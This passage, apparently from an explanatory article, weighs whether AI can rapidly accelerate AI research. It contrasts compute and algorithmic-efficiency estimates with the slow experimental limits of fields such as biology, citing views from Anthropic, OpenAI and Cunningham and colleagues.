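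This result is very rough, and both numbers could easily change. They also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With everything else in the calculation unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But the reported fourfold gain is probably too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point, below both thresholds. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

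### What each side infers

People who expect rapid progress infer that the objection largely doesn't apply to AI research, the field that matters most. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs in AI are years apart, that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that its models already do this work well. It adds that judgement may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. If so, slow experiments in other fields would matter less, because an AI good at AI research might discover how to learn from far fewer observations. Cunningham and colleagues also consider that possible.

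Sceptics infer that AI research faces the same limit. Researchers test ideas in large training runs, much as drug developers test drugs in clinical trials, and they have no exact score for a promising idea. Cunningham and colleagues partly support this view. They expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and less with new network designs. The easily checked improvements could come quickly and then stall until AI also helps with new designs. They also think an acceleration could stay narrow, with rapid gains in software, games and mathematics but slow ones in messier work. Anthropic itself says that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

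The evidence from 2026 fits the sceptics' account of whole research projects better than the optimists', but it fits the optimists' account of engineering very well. The limit on computing is looser than the limits in biology. A company with enough money can rent twice as many chips and run twice as many experiments, but it can't measure a five-year survival rate in less than five years, however much it spends. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. But that growth depends on power stations, chip factories and public consent, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
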